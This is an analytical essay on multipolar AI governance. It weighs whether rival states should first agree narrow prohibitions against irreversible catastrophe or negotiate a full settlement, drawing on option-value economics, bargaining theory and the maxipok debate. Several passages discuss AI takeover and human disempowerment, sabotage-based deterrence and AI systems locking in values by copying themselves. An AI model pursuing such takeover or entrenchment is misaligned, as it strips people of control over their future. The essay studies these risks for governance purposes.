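# Preventing irreversible catastrophe or reaching full agreement first in multipolar AI governance

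## The two aims and what an interim norm is

Multipolar AI governance is the attempt to govern advanced artificial intelligence when several actors have power over the technology and none can impose its will on all the others. These actors have to decide what to secure first. One aim is to prevent irreversible catastrophe, a very large harm that no later decision could undo. To do this, the parties quickly agree on the few rules that would prevent such harms and leave everything else open. The other aim is full agreement, which settles all the main disputed questions, from limits on development to the division of the gains. The two aims are logically compatible, but in practice pursuing them requires the same negotiators and political attention and, if AI develops fast, has to happen in the same few years.

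Suppose two rival states lead in AI and a third is some way behind. The two leading states could sign a short list of prohibitions this year. They might ban giving an AI system authority over nuclear launch, training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and publishing online any model that could help a small group build a biological weapon. Or they could spend several years negotiating a complete treaty that includes the third state.

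The states' relative positions may change during a three-year negotiation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A seven-month lead could vanish and return more than once before the treaty is finished, and the third state could buy chips, build data centres and take the lead. The short list has a different weakness. The third state has signed nothing, nobody has settled who profits from AI or who may use it for what, and the two leaders may lose their reason to keep talking once the worst danger has passed.

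### Who counts as a party

Writers on AI usually explain "multipolar" by its opposite, a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of the world under it. A world government with real power would fit, and so would a single AI system that nobody could oppose. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on an AI alignment research forum, Arnold and Dakara call a scenario multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world.

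*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum that runs from one superintelligent system under one global authority to a loose network of people, AI agents and hybrids that cooperate through shared protocols. A handful of governments, each with its own nationalised AI project, would sit in the middle, and most of the argument about treaties concerns this part of the spectrum. The essay finds dangers in both directions. With many powers, dangerous technology spreads, any of them may attempt a takeover, and self-interest can trap them all in an outcome that none wanted. Concentrating power in one place may make a single set of values permanent and allow a single failure to bring down the whole system. During a shift from many powers to one, the mere expectation that one side will take over might also lead rivals to strike first.

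States are the obvious parties to a treaty because they sign treaties and command armies, but they do not make most of the decisions that a treaty would regulate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on Matthijs Maas's book about global AI governance, points out that a small number of private companies largely decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A state's promise is therefore about as reliable as its control over its companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds universities, research institutions and open-source communities to the list of actors and observes that none of them can coordinate AI development alone.

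A list that long is of little use to a negotiator. A more practical test is whether an agreement would fail without a given actor's compliance. This test excludes a typical university but includes a group of programmers able to publish a dangerous model, even though nobody would offer the group a seat at a summit. Most states have had no seat either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* recounts a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that a hundred other states belonged to none.

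AI systems may one day pass the same test. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers futures in which several advanced systems, alone or together with people, bargain over territory or resources. It focuses on bargaining failure, where each party ends up much worse off than under a deal they could have reached. This could happen even if each system were faithful to its owner, just as the American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war in 1962 although both regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Greater intelligence would not be enough to prevent it either, on this account, because two very capable bargainers can still hold incompatible ideas of a fair offer and may have committed themselves to refusing anything less. If people let AI systems make commitments, those commitments will bind or break an agreement just as a government's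 do, whether or not the systems have interests of their own.

### What makes a catastrophe irreversible

Most discussions start from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (2002) applies the term to risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) restates this as either the early extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a severe and lasting loss of its chances to develop in desirable ways. The later wording makes it clearer that a civilisation could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example by stagnating permanently. Under both definitions, whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether recovery remains possible, not on the number of deaths.

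People often use "irreversible" for two kinds of harm. The first is physically impossible to undo, such as the extinction of a species of thinking beings or the release of a file that thousands of strangers have since copied. People could undo the second in principle, but only by winning a war, overthrowing a government or persuading every signatory of a treaty. The boundary between them is not sharp, because a harm is effectively permanent if nobody will ever be able to do what is needed to undo it.

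Extinction is clearly irreversible, but permanent disempowerment by AI is a slightly harder case. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think that extinction would likely follow. If people instead lived on in comfort but with no say in anything, no law of physics would forbid them to regain control. But the AI systems would outmatch them in every strategically important activity, so no human decision could restore control, and the outcome would still be irreversible under the second half of the definition. Whether every such outcome is a catastrophe is a separate question. Someone might agree that the change was irreversible but deny that it was a disaster, because they thought the AI systems would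 realise the potential of intelligent life better than people could.

A great-power war that civilisation survives is not, strictly speaking, an irreversible catastrophe. *Existential Risks* classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk, since humanity could eventually recover, but adds that an endurable risk can still be horrible and wholly unacceptable. Read strictly, a rule against irreversible catastrophe would therefore permit a war that killed a hundred million people. Few governments would want a short list of catastrophes to prevent that left out such a war. There are reasons to include it even on the strict reading, because it could lead to irreversible catastrophe. The victor might entrench itself, the combatants might rush untested AI systems into use, and the weapons of a later decade might leave no survivors. Barnett and Scher list war between great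 powers alongside loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless actors, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a global authoritarian regime.

Lock-in means a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that has become extremely hard to change. Its duration is a misleading measure of how bad it is. *Existential Risks* counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade among the endurable risks. By duration alone, a regime guaranteed to last forty years would be four times as bad, but it might be far worse than that, depending on what its leaders do with the time.

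*Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a short post by William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes the mechanism and calls it lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very probable that they will last another twenty, and use the twenty to develop the means to last another forty. They never need a plan for eternal rule, as long as they can use each period of security to gain a longer one.

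An illustrative calculation shows how much that last condition matters. If the first period lasts ten years and each later period lasts half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twenty years. If each period instead lasts twice as long as the one before, ten periods total 10,230 years. If the leaders have a 5% chance of failing in each period, their chance of surviving all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The danger comes from a risk of overthrow that falls as the regime ages, since a regime that faced the same 5% risk in every *decade* would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

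Entrenchment can also deepen without lasting longer at first. A group may begin by securing its own position and only later fix particular laws or values. Forethought's post suggests that the whole world might likewise commit to some minimal set of norms, which might then lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can make an order last forever. MacAskill thinks we can probably reach lock-in escape velocity already, given how soon artificial general intelligence may arrive. The post offers no historical test of this, and history gives some reason for doubt, since past rulers who seemed immovable grew old, quarrelled over the succession or lost wars. The argument depends on advanced AI removing enough of these ways of losing power.

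Publicly releasing a model's weights is physically irreversible but, unlike the earlier cases, not necessarily catastrophic. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Once a developer publishes them, no one can collect all the copies. Still, a release may do no harm, and developers have published the weights of many models without catastrophe. Release becomes a candidate for a short list only when the model has capabilities that would be ruinous in the wrong hands. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to be openly released by default. They doubt that defensive technology would keep pace, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Even someone less worried about attack has reason to treat release with care, because a government that later wanted to restrict the model could no longer do so.

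The last case is a ban that can never be lifted. Finke notes that some authors advise never developing certain levels of AI capability. If such a ban held forever and AI would have brought very large benefits, the 2013 definition could class the ban itself as an existential catastrophe, because civilisation would be stuck below what it might have become. A permanent ban would be hard to write into a treaty, since Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty at any time if all of them consent, even if it has no termination clause. But unanimity gives each party a veto, and Finke warns that some actor might spend resources on keeping an agreement in force after safe development had become possible. Barnett and Scher, who favour a worldwide halt, rate the risk of bad lock-in under their own proposal as middling, and its risks of loss of control,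 misuse and war as low. A permanent ban is hard to reverse, but it becomes irreversible only if the body that enforces it can defeat every attempt at repeal, at which point the ban has become an entrenched regime.

The difference between an act that is physically irreversible and one that is costly to reverse matters to anyone drafting a rule because it affects enforcement. Inspectors who discover a week late that model weights have been published cannot undo the release, but if they find an illegal data centre a week into its construction, the other parties still have months to respond.

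### What a full agreement would have to settle

A full agreement would need answers on at least these points:

- Limits: which systems and which amounts of computing power the parties restrict, and how they revise the figures as the technology changes.
- Verification: what inspectors may see, and what evidence every party will accept.
- Enforcement: what follows a breach. Finke describes one end of the range as sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, and the other as an arrangement in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them.
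- Shares of benefit and power: who receives the income, who has access to the strongest systems, and who votes on changes.
- Use: what the parties may do with advanced AI. Medical research would raise few objections and the spread of one state's ideology would raise many. Fundamental physics lies between, since it could yield energy sources or weapons.

The list can be longer. Forethought's post describes a global constitutional convention that would also allocate the resources of space and decide what rights AI systems have.

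These points differ greatly in difficulty. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, has studied how states could prepare a text in advance and adopt it after a crisis. It argues that even for a first draft, states must align on the key obligations, the technical and political language, the means of implementation and, in general terms, compliance and enforcement. It gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an addition to the ozone layer treaties, which states agreed on more quickly because a draft had been prepared beforehand. That covers the first three items above but not the last two, where one party's gain is most plainly another's loss.

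States can agree to limit AI without agreeing on why. Finke observes that signatories must agree on their reasons for the limits before they can tell whether the risks have passed, and those reasons might include runaway AI systems, a military imbalance, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Two states could sign the same cap on computing power, one because it fears extinction and the other because it fears unemployment, and find out only years later that they disagree about when to raise it.

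The parties to a full agreement would keep their separate powers, so the world would not become a singleton. They could still break the agreement, which is why enforcement is on the list.

### Interim coexistence norms and their neighbours

An interim coexistence norm is a limited rule, written or tacit, that lets rivals live alongside each other while the larger questions stay open. Each side knows which acts to avoid and expects the other to avoid them too, but neither has conceded anything about the final settlement. The two leading states in the opening example would have such a norm if they kept AI away from nuclear launch while still disputing who should own the most capable systems. They would not need a signed agreement, as long as both knew the rule and relied on it.

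An interim norm resembles several other arrangements, such as a ceasefire. But a ceasefire stops a fight that has already begun, and usually covers only the fighting. Rivals can adopt an interim norm in peacetime, about conduct that has not yet harmed anyone. With AI they would have to adopt it before any harm occurred, because a rule against an irreversible act is useless once someone has committed it.

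A pause stops an activity altogether for a time. Barnett and Scher's Halt, for example, is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades of research. An interim norm may include a pause but often lets most work continue. Finke's model agreement caps the computing power used in training, but developers would still make progress by improving their data and algorithms. One country can pause by itself, as the leading one does for a month in an example from Forethought, but a norm needs at least two parties who rely on each other's restraint.

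A permanent partial treaty is harder to distinguish from an interim norm, because the two may have identical text. Two governments that ban a class of weapon might consider the matter closed, or they might see the ban as a minimum to be extended later. The ban is an interim norm if they treat the remaining questions as open and expect to return to them, but the text does not always show this. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with particular criteria for when the whole treaty would lapse. The treaties mostly regulate withdrawal by a state before the goal has been reached. An agreement meant to be provisional can therefore look permanent, and it can become permanent if nobody returns to it.

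Under mere deterrence, states hold back out of fear of what the other side will do, without any rule. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, each state holds back because a rival would sabotage any bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher, who analyse the idea under the name Threat of Sabotage, say it would be stable only while states can see into and damage one another's projects. Both conditions probably hold as long as training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they could cease to hold. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to building a strategy on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

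A norm differs from a threat most clearly in the assurance it gives. Under a norm, a state knows what it may do without being attacked, because the parties share an understanding of what is allowed. Under deterrence alone, it has to guess how much progress its rival will tolerate, and a wrong guess can start the conflict both were trying to avoid. The two can still overlap. Years of mutual fear can produce a shared understanding of what provokes retaliation, which at some point becomes a tacit norm. A norm between rivals with no common government also usually has some threat behind it.

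### Why rivals may fail to reach a deal

Every version of the choice is affected by what bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if negotiation fails. It determines what each will accept. Suppose two states will fight over something worth 100 to each if talks fail. Each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 15 from the fighting. Failure is worth 50 minus 15, or 35, to each state, so both should prefer any division that gives each at least 35. If one state grows strong enough to win seven times in ten, its disagreement point rises to 55 and its rival's falls to 15. It will now refuse the even split it would have accepted before. This is one reason states race while they negotiate, since a lead in AI may win a state better terms even if nobody fights.

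Conflict in this example destroys 30 units that the two sides could have shared, so a bargain that both prefer is always available. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) showed that this holds under very broad conditions and explained why rational states might still fight. One reason is that they hide their strength and resolve and have reasons to bluff about both. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later.

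Suppose that the two states are equal today and both know that one will have the seven-in-ten advantage next year. They could agree on an even split now, but next year the stronger state could demand as much as 85 and leave its rival 15, which is all the rival would then get by fighting. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight today for 35. Both would be better off with a lasting even split, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep to one. Fearon traces preventive war between rational states to this inability to commit, rather than to the growth of power itself. A state that expects to gain a decisive lead through AI has the same problem, even if its intentions are sincere.

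Verification is how parties check that the others are complying. It bears on both of Fearon's answers, because inspection reveals hidden capabilities and exposes a breach while the others can still react. A clear rule may still be impossible to check. Finke distinguishes a condition with unambiguous wording from evidence that every signatory trusts. Counting the chips in a declared data centre is manageable, but proving that no undeclared data centre exists is much harder. Verification eases the commitment problem without removing it, because an inspector can report a violation but cannot punish it.

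### The possible orders

Parties who put catastrophe first would agree on the prohibitions and take up the larger questions afterwards. Barnett and Scher's plan follows this order. They would first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work, which they think should appeal even to people who see no need to use it yet. A halt would come later, and they list among its drawbacks that it is not a complete strategy.

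Parties who put full agreement first would sign nothing until they had settled everything. A state behind in the race might insist on this because its consent to safety rules may be the only thing it has to trade. Once it has given that consent, the leaders no longer need to offer it a share of anything. In the meantime, the dangers continue and everyone's disagreement point keeps moving.

The remaining possibility is to pursue both aims at once, with a few prohibitions in force while talks on the full settlement continue. This is roughly how Forethought's imagined convention works. Delegates from every country have one month to write a constitution for the world after human-level AI, and if they need longer, they can adopt a temporary one for a year and renegotiate it. Pursuing both aims takes more effort than pursuing one, and it lets parties use one set of commitments as leverage over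 the other. A party that expects to do badly in the talks on shares can threaten to leave the prohibitions, which makes the rules meant to keep everyone safe during the talks open to negotiation too.

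## The argument for putting irreversible catastrophe first

The case for agreeing on the prohibitions first joins an idea from environmental economics, about decisions that nobody can take back, to one from moral philosophy, about how much survival matters compared with everything else. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Nobody could ever undo some of the possible outcomes of advanced AI.
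- Parties can renegotiate a bad agreement.
- People will know more later about which systems are dangerous and what they want from them.
- The parties should therefore rule out the irreversible outcomes now and settle the rest afterwards.

Almost nobody disputes that extinction would be permanent, but the argument has other difficulties. Some agreements are very hard to reopen, the parties do not always learn anything by waiting, and a state that holds back may lose to one that does not. Even if preventing catastrophe should come first, the parties would still have to decide how much to give up for the prohibitions.

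### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide whether to develop a natural area when the development would be permanent and its consequences were uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the problem. An owner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone and choose again in the next period. Some unknown fact, θ, determines what the land will be worth in each state, and the owner learns θ just before the second choice. For an owner who leaves the land alone today, the expected value over both periods is

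B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Here B₁(0) is the benefit of undeveloped land in the first period, B₂ is the benefit in the second period with the land undeveloped (0) or developed (1), and E means the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who ignores the prospect of learning would instead calculate

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The two figures differ only in whether the owner picks the better option after learning θ or the option that looks better on average. Picking afterwards can never be worse, so the first figure is always at least as large as the second. Arrow and Fisher called the gap quasi-option value, which later writers often shorten to option value. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility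 and a chance to learn.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year, starting from a dispute over whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for planners who are neutral about risk, so they too have a reason to wait.

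An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A government is considering an irreversible step, such as deploying a new kind of AI system, with a 0.9 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.1 probability of a loss of 80. The expected value of acting now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, which is positive, so the step would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But suppose a year of study would reveal which outcome to expect and reduce the expected value by 1. The government would then go ahead only if the step was safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

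These figures are easy to mislabel. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning, given that one has waited, from the net value of waiting. Learning is worth 8 here, because a government that waited a year and learned nothing would end up with 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 8. The net value of waiting is only 7, because acting now was already worth 1.

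The government should therefore act only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information, a rule that Bernanke (1980) stated for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. Sometimes this rule favors acting now. If the chance of failure in the example were 1% instead of 10%, acting now would be worth 9.1 and waiting 8.9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

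### Whether waiting teaches anything

The option to postpone a decision has no value to someone who will learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between independent and dependent learning, which matters a good deal for AI. Under independent learning, the information comes from a source other than development. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Under dependent learning, only development produces the information. An oil company may not know whether a structure off the California coast holds oil in commercial quantities until it drills exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development now.

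Some questions about AI can probably be answered without building more capable systems. Researchers can study how a training method affects honesty in small models, and inspectors can practise checking data centres while a cap is in force. But some facts about systems far more capable than today's may become known only when somebody builds one. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt assumes that research can produce justified confidence without frontier development. If it can't, a halt would keep the choice open but wouldn't make it any easier.

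Fisher and Hanemann point out that if a little development reveals most of what one needs to know, the best policy may lie between no development and full development. For an AI agreement, this favours a cap that the parties raise in small steps, with time to study each new level, over either a total ban or no limit. The original results came from models in which the best choice was always all or nothing, whereas a cap on computing power can take any value. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that this preference fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. A government under pressure to show economic growth before the next election might be in roughly that position.

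The premise that parties can renegotiate a bad agreement is weaker. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) examined policies that might prove impossible to adjust. The best initial investment is lower if the danger is being unable to cut back later, higher if the danger is being unable to expand, and could be either if both are possible. An AI agreement could become impossible to adjust if one party vetoed every change. Option value is then a reason to sign agreements that the parties can later change, not a general reason to sign quickly. It is also a reason to weigh the chance of being stuck with a bad rule against the chance of an irreversible disaster without a rule.

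### A rival who does not wait

So far the example has had a single decision-maker. In a multipolar world, a rival may take the step during the year of study. Suppose that it does so with probability q, knowing no more than the government that is waiting. If the step succeeds, the rival takes the gain and the waiting government gets nothing. If it fails, the waiting government suffers the full loss of 80, because this kind of failure does not stop at a border. On average, the rival's blind attempt costs the waiting government 8. The value of waiting becomes

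9(1 − q) − 8q − 1 = 8 − 17q

Acting now is still worth 1 if acting first shuts the rival out, so it is better than waiting once q exceeds 7/17, or about 0.41. At q = 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5, and the government would do better to act now, even with a one in ten chance of disaster. In Bernanke's terms, the information is still worth 8, but the cost of deferring has risen from 1 to 1 + 17q.

The rival can make the same calculation. If each government thinks the other is more likely than not to rush, both will rush, even if neither is reckless or hostile and both know that a year's study would probably make the step safe. A private decision by one government to be careful does not help much, because it does not lower q and may raise it if the rival sees a chance to catch up. A rule that binds both sides does lower q, and it need not work perfectly to help. If an agreement with inspections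 cut the chance of a rival's attempt from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of waiting would rise from −0.5 to 6.3.

The figure of 8 also assumes that the government keeps the whole gain if the step turns out to be safe. Under a rule that holds both sides back, they would have to divide the gain or race for it when the year ended. A government that expects a share s of the gain values a secure wait at 9s − 1, which is more than the 1 from acting immediately only if s is above 2/9, about 22%. The parties can therefore leave the exact division open, but a party that expects almost nothing has a reason to reject even a rule that would keep everyone safe.

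In this example, a larger possible loss gives each side less reason to race. If failure meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 80, acting now would be worth −91, and waiting would be the better choice unless q exceeded about 0.91. Rushing makes little sense when one's own failure is as fatal as the rival's. But extinction-level stakes restrain a race only if the parties don't overestimate their own safety. Suppose the government puts its own chance of failure at 5% and its rival's at 10%. It will then rush once q exceeds about 0.45, although it expects to lose 40.5 by doing so, because it thinks the rival's attempt would be worse.

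### Maxipok

The parties can use option value to work out what to decide first, but not how much to concede for it. A government asked to give up bargaining power for a safety rule can reasonably ask how much survival matters compared with the other things a settlement would decide. The boldest answer is Bostrom's maxipok principle, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper presents the principle as a way for existential risk to guide action. In AI diplomacy, negotiators who followed it would accept almost any terms on shares, votes and permitted uses in return for a slightly better chance of avoiding catastrophe.

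MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, set out to show that this is a mistake even for someone who cares above all about the very long-term future. They split the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if it is avoided. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which one wastes the opportunity to act, and x marks the action. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the gain from the action is

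(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse. Someone following Maxipok considers only the first term.

Their example is a future in which small terrorist groups could build a biological weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. The probability of survival would rise from 0.99 (P_b) to 1 (Pₓ), while the value of the future if civilisation survives would fall from 100 (K_b) to 95 (Kₓ). The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the government would leave the world 4 points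 worse off, yet it would be the right choice under Maxipok because it reduces the risk of extinction.

The example shows that the principle can go wrong, but whether it does depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the baseline would be worth 90 and the world government 95, so maxipok would give the right answer. The two options are equally good when the risk is 5%. On Barnett and Scher's view of superintelligence, the risk is far higher than that, and a 5% loss of value would be well worth accepting to remove it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should examine much more carefully what would be given up to remove it.

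### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures in which humanity survives hardly differed in value. It depends on a premise that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy: possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and the other with very high value, and no action can produce an outcome whose value lies between or outside them. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing that they do.

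MacAskill and Assadi argue against the view that any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to ideal. On that view, a society that has reached 1% of the possible value is already on its way to 90%. They give the example of an immortal dictator who holds all power. Such a person might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

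A subtler version of the same hope is that very rich people might run out of selfish things to want and spend almost all their remaining wealth on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Competitive wants can also be impossible to satisfy. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. And people who do spend on their ideals may have the wrong ones, and might, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

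Value might instead have a ceiling that is easy to reach. A hundred billion happy, free people at peace on a thriving Earth sounds close to as good as things could get, and few would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. If so, nearly every future that avoids disaster would be near the ceiling. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that the world is not there already. Suffering also does not seem to have a matching floor, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the badness of the worst possible future would then so far outweigh the goodness of the best that even a tiny chance of the worst would make survival bad on average. Someone who held this view might want to hasten extinction, which is the opposite of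 what maxipok recommends.

The last defence holds that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that the rest are close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi take this more seriously and remain agnostic. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But people sense light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, which suggests that feelings may not reach such extremes. Neither point provides much evidence about civilisations a million years from now, as MacAskill and Assadi more or less admit.

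Their better argument works even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of the future, and only some of them may choose that use. If those groups control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of the value it could have had, and nothing pushes that figure towards 0% or 100%. Shifting a little power from one group to another would then change the long-term value of civilisation without changing the chance of catastrophe.

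This argument is strongest when there are only a few groups. With thousands of them, successes and failures would average out, so the total would be hard to influence and surviving until the division would again matter most. Negotiations over AI are likely to involve few groups. Two or three powers might decide who gets access to the strongest systems, and so perhaps who controls most of what comes afterwards.

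The other general objection is based on uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to an all-or-nothing picture of the future and some to a continuous one ends up assigning plenty of probability to outcomes in the middle. One could reply that the stakes are far higher if the all-or-nothing picture is true, so it should dominate the decision. MacAskill and Assadi answer that, by the same reasoning, a still more extreme picture should dominate that one, and so on without end.

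### Lock-in without a catastrophe

This matters only if differences between surviving civilisations last. MacAskill and Assadi think they can, and that this century is at least as likely to lock in some set of values, institutions or shares of power as to bring extinction. The opposing view is that empires fall and constitutions change, so perhaps only extinction leaves a permanent mark.

They describe two ways this could happen. An AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to check that its goals had not drifted. No human police force or priesthood has been able to do that. The other way is through space settlement. Enormous distances may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so the first group to claim one might hold it and preserve its own values there indefinitely.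 In either case, ordinary political decisions made earlier could determine who is in charge when control becomes permanent.

Both mechanisms are speculative. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) is not convinced that they make lock-in as serious a concern as extinction. Most attempts to change the distant future have failed, often within years. AI might remove one of the usual limits on tyranny, the tyrant's death, but technological breakthroughs have also tended to upset existing balances of power. Hutchinson remains unsure but is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight than before.

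MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that he sees a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He sees a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance if the effect must also be predictable. These are personal estimates, and another commenter asked whether they accounted for technologies in the next 75 years that could make the world much easier to destroy.

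The comparison is also less relevant to AI treaties than it looks. MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered humanity would still settle space, so an AI takeover counts towards his 50%, not his 1%. Preventing a takeover is one of the main purposes of a short list of prohibitions, and his figures give no reason to rank that purpose below a fair division of power.

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if the effects of everything except extinction fade away, this supports only the narrower rule of keeping some civilisation of human origin in existence, not maxipok. A civilisation run by AI systems that had killed everyone would satisfy that rule, so hardly any government would accept a treaty based on it.

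### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite counterexamples. It should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules the same people could have followed. MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter claim that, whenever the long-term stakes are highest, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. They suggest that "nearly the best" might mean 90% of the greatest possible impact and "close to the best" might mean 88%. One can reject this claim and still think that a negotiator who aims to prevent catastrophe will usually do well.

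*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* points out that extinction and other existential catastrophes have a clear mechanism that makes their effects last, while most other plans for improving the distant future depend on much more speculative chains of cause and effect. Negotiators can be fairly sure that a ban on AI control of nuclear launch helps prevent a permanent loss, but much less sure that a particular voting rule in a new agency will still matter in five hundred years. As an alternative, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events around which decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. It is hard to see how negotiators would measure that.

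One could also defend maxipok by counting more things as existential catastrophes. Perhaps most lock-ins that steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would make it lose more than nine-tenths of its potential value. Preventing them would then already be part of maxipok. This may be true, but it makes the principle much less useful to diplomats. The parties can keep a list of catastrophes short because they can recognise the items on it. If it includes any constitution that might waste most of the future, they cannot draft the list without having the argument about values that they wanted to postpone.

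Maxipok can also fail to give an answer. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, objected that nobody knows how to reduce the risk from AI. Slowing development might reduce it, but it might be safer to press on and solve the technical problem before somebody less careful builds a dangerous system. This is a fair criticism of the principle as advice to one company or state. It has less force against an agreement, because the usual reason for pressing on is that others will not stop. This is q in the earlier example, and a rule that binds everyone lowers it. The objection still stands where a rule cannot reach everyone, or where slowing down would leave the hard technical questions unanswered.

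### What is left of the priority

Several of MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions are interim measures, and they do not conclude that the parties should settle everything first. The measures include international agreements or caps on computing power that delay artificial general intelligence, clauses that require states to reauthorise major treaties, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They also want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern AI. Their objection to maxipok and the argument from option value both imply that parties should be slow to make a distribution of power permanent, which a full agreement signed early could do.

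The priority that can still be defended concerns the order of decisions and does not justify trading everything for safety. It applies where a harm is permanent, where delay will teach the parties something, and where the rule restrains enough of those who could cause the harm. The rule itself must also be reversible, and the example of the strong world government shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the governments set it up for a limited time, it removes the 1% risk of extinction, and the danger has passed when its term ends. The 5% loss now occurs only if the government refuses to dissolve. Ignoring losses during the temporary period, which are tiny compared with the whole future, the arrangement is worth having if the chance of refusal is below 20%, but above 20% the world would do better to accept the risk from terrorists.

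## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on values

Two states can sign the same limit on AI for different reasons, without either having to persuade the other. This is the main practical argument for a narrow agreement, and it is partly right. The parties can leave their reasons out of the text, but their differences still matter when they choose the exact terms and if one of them becomes strong enough to ignore the rule.

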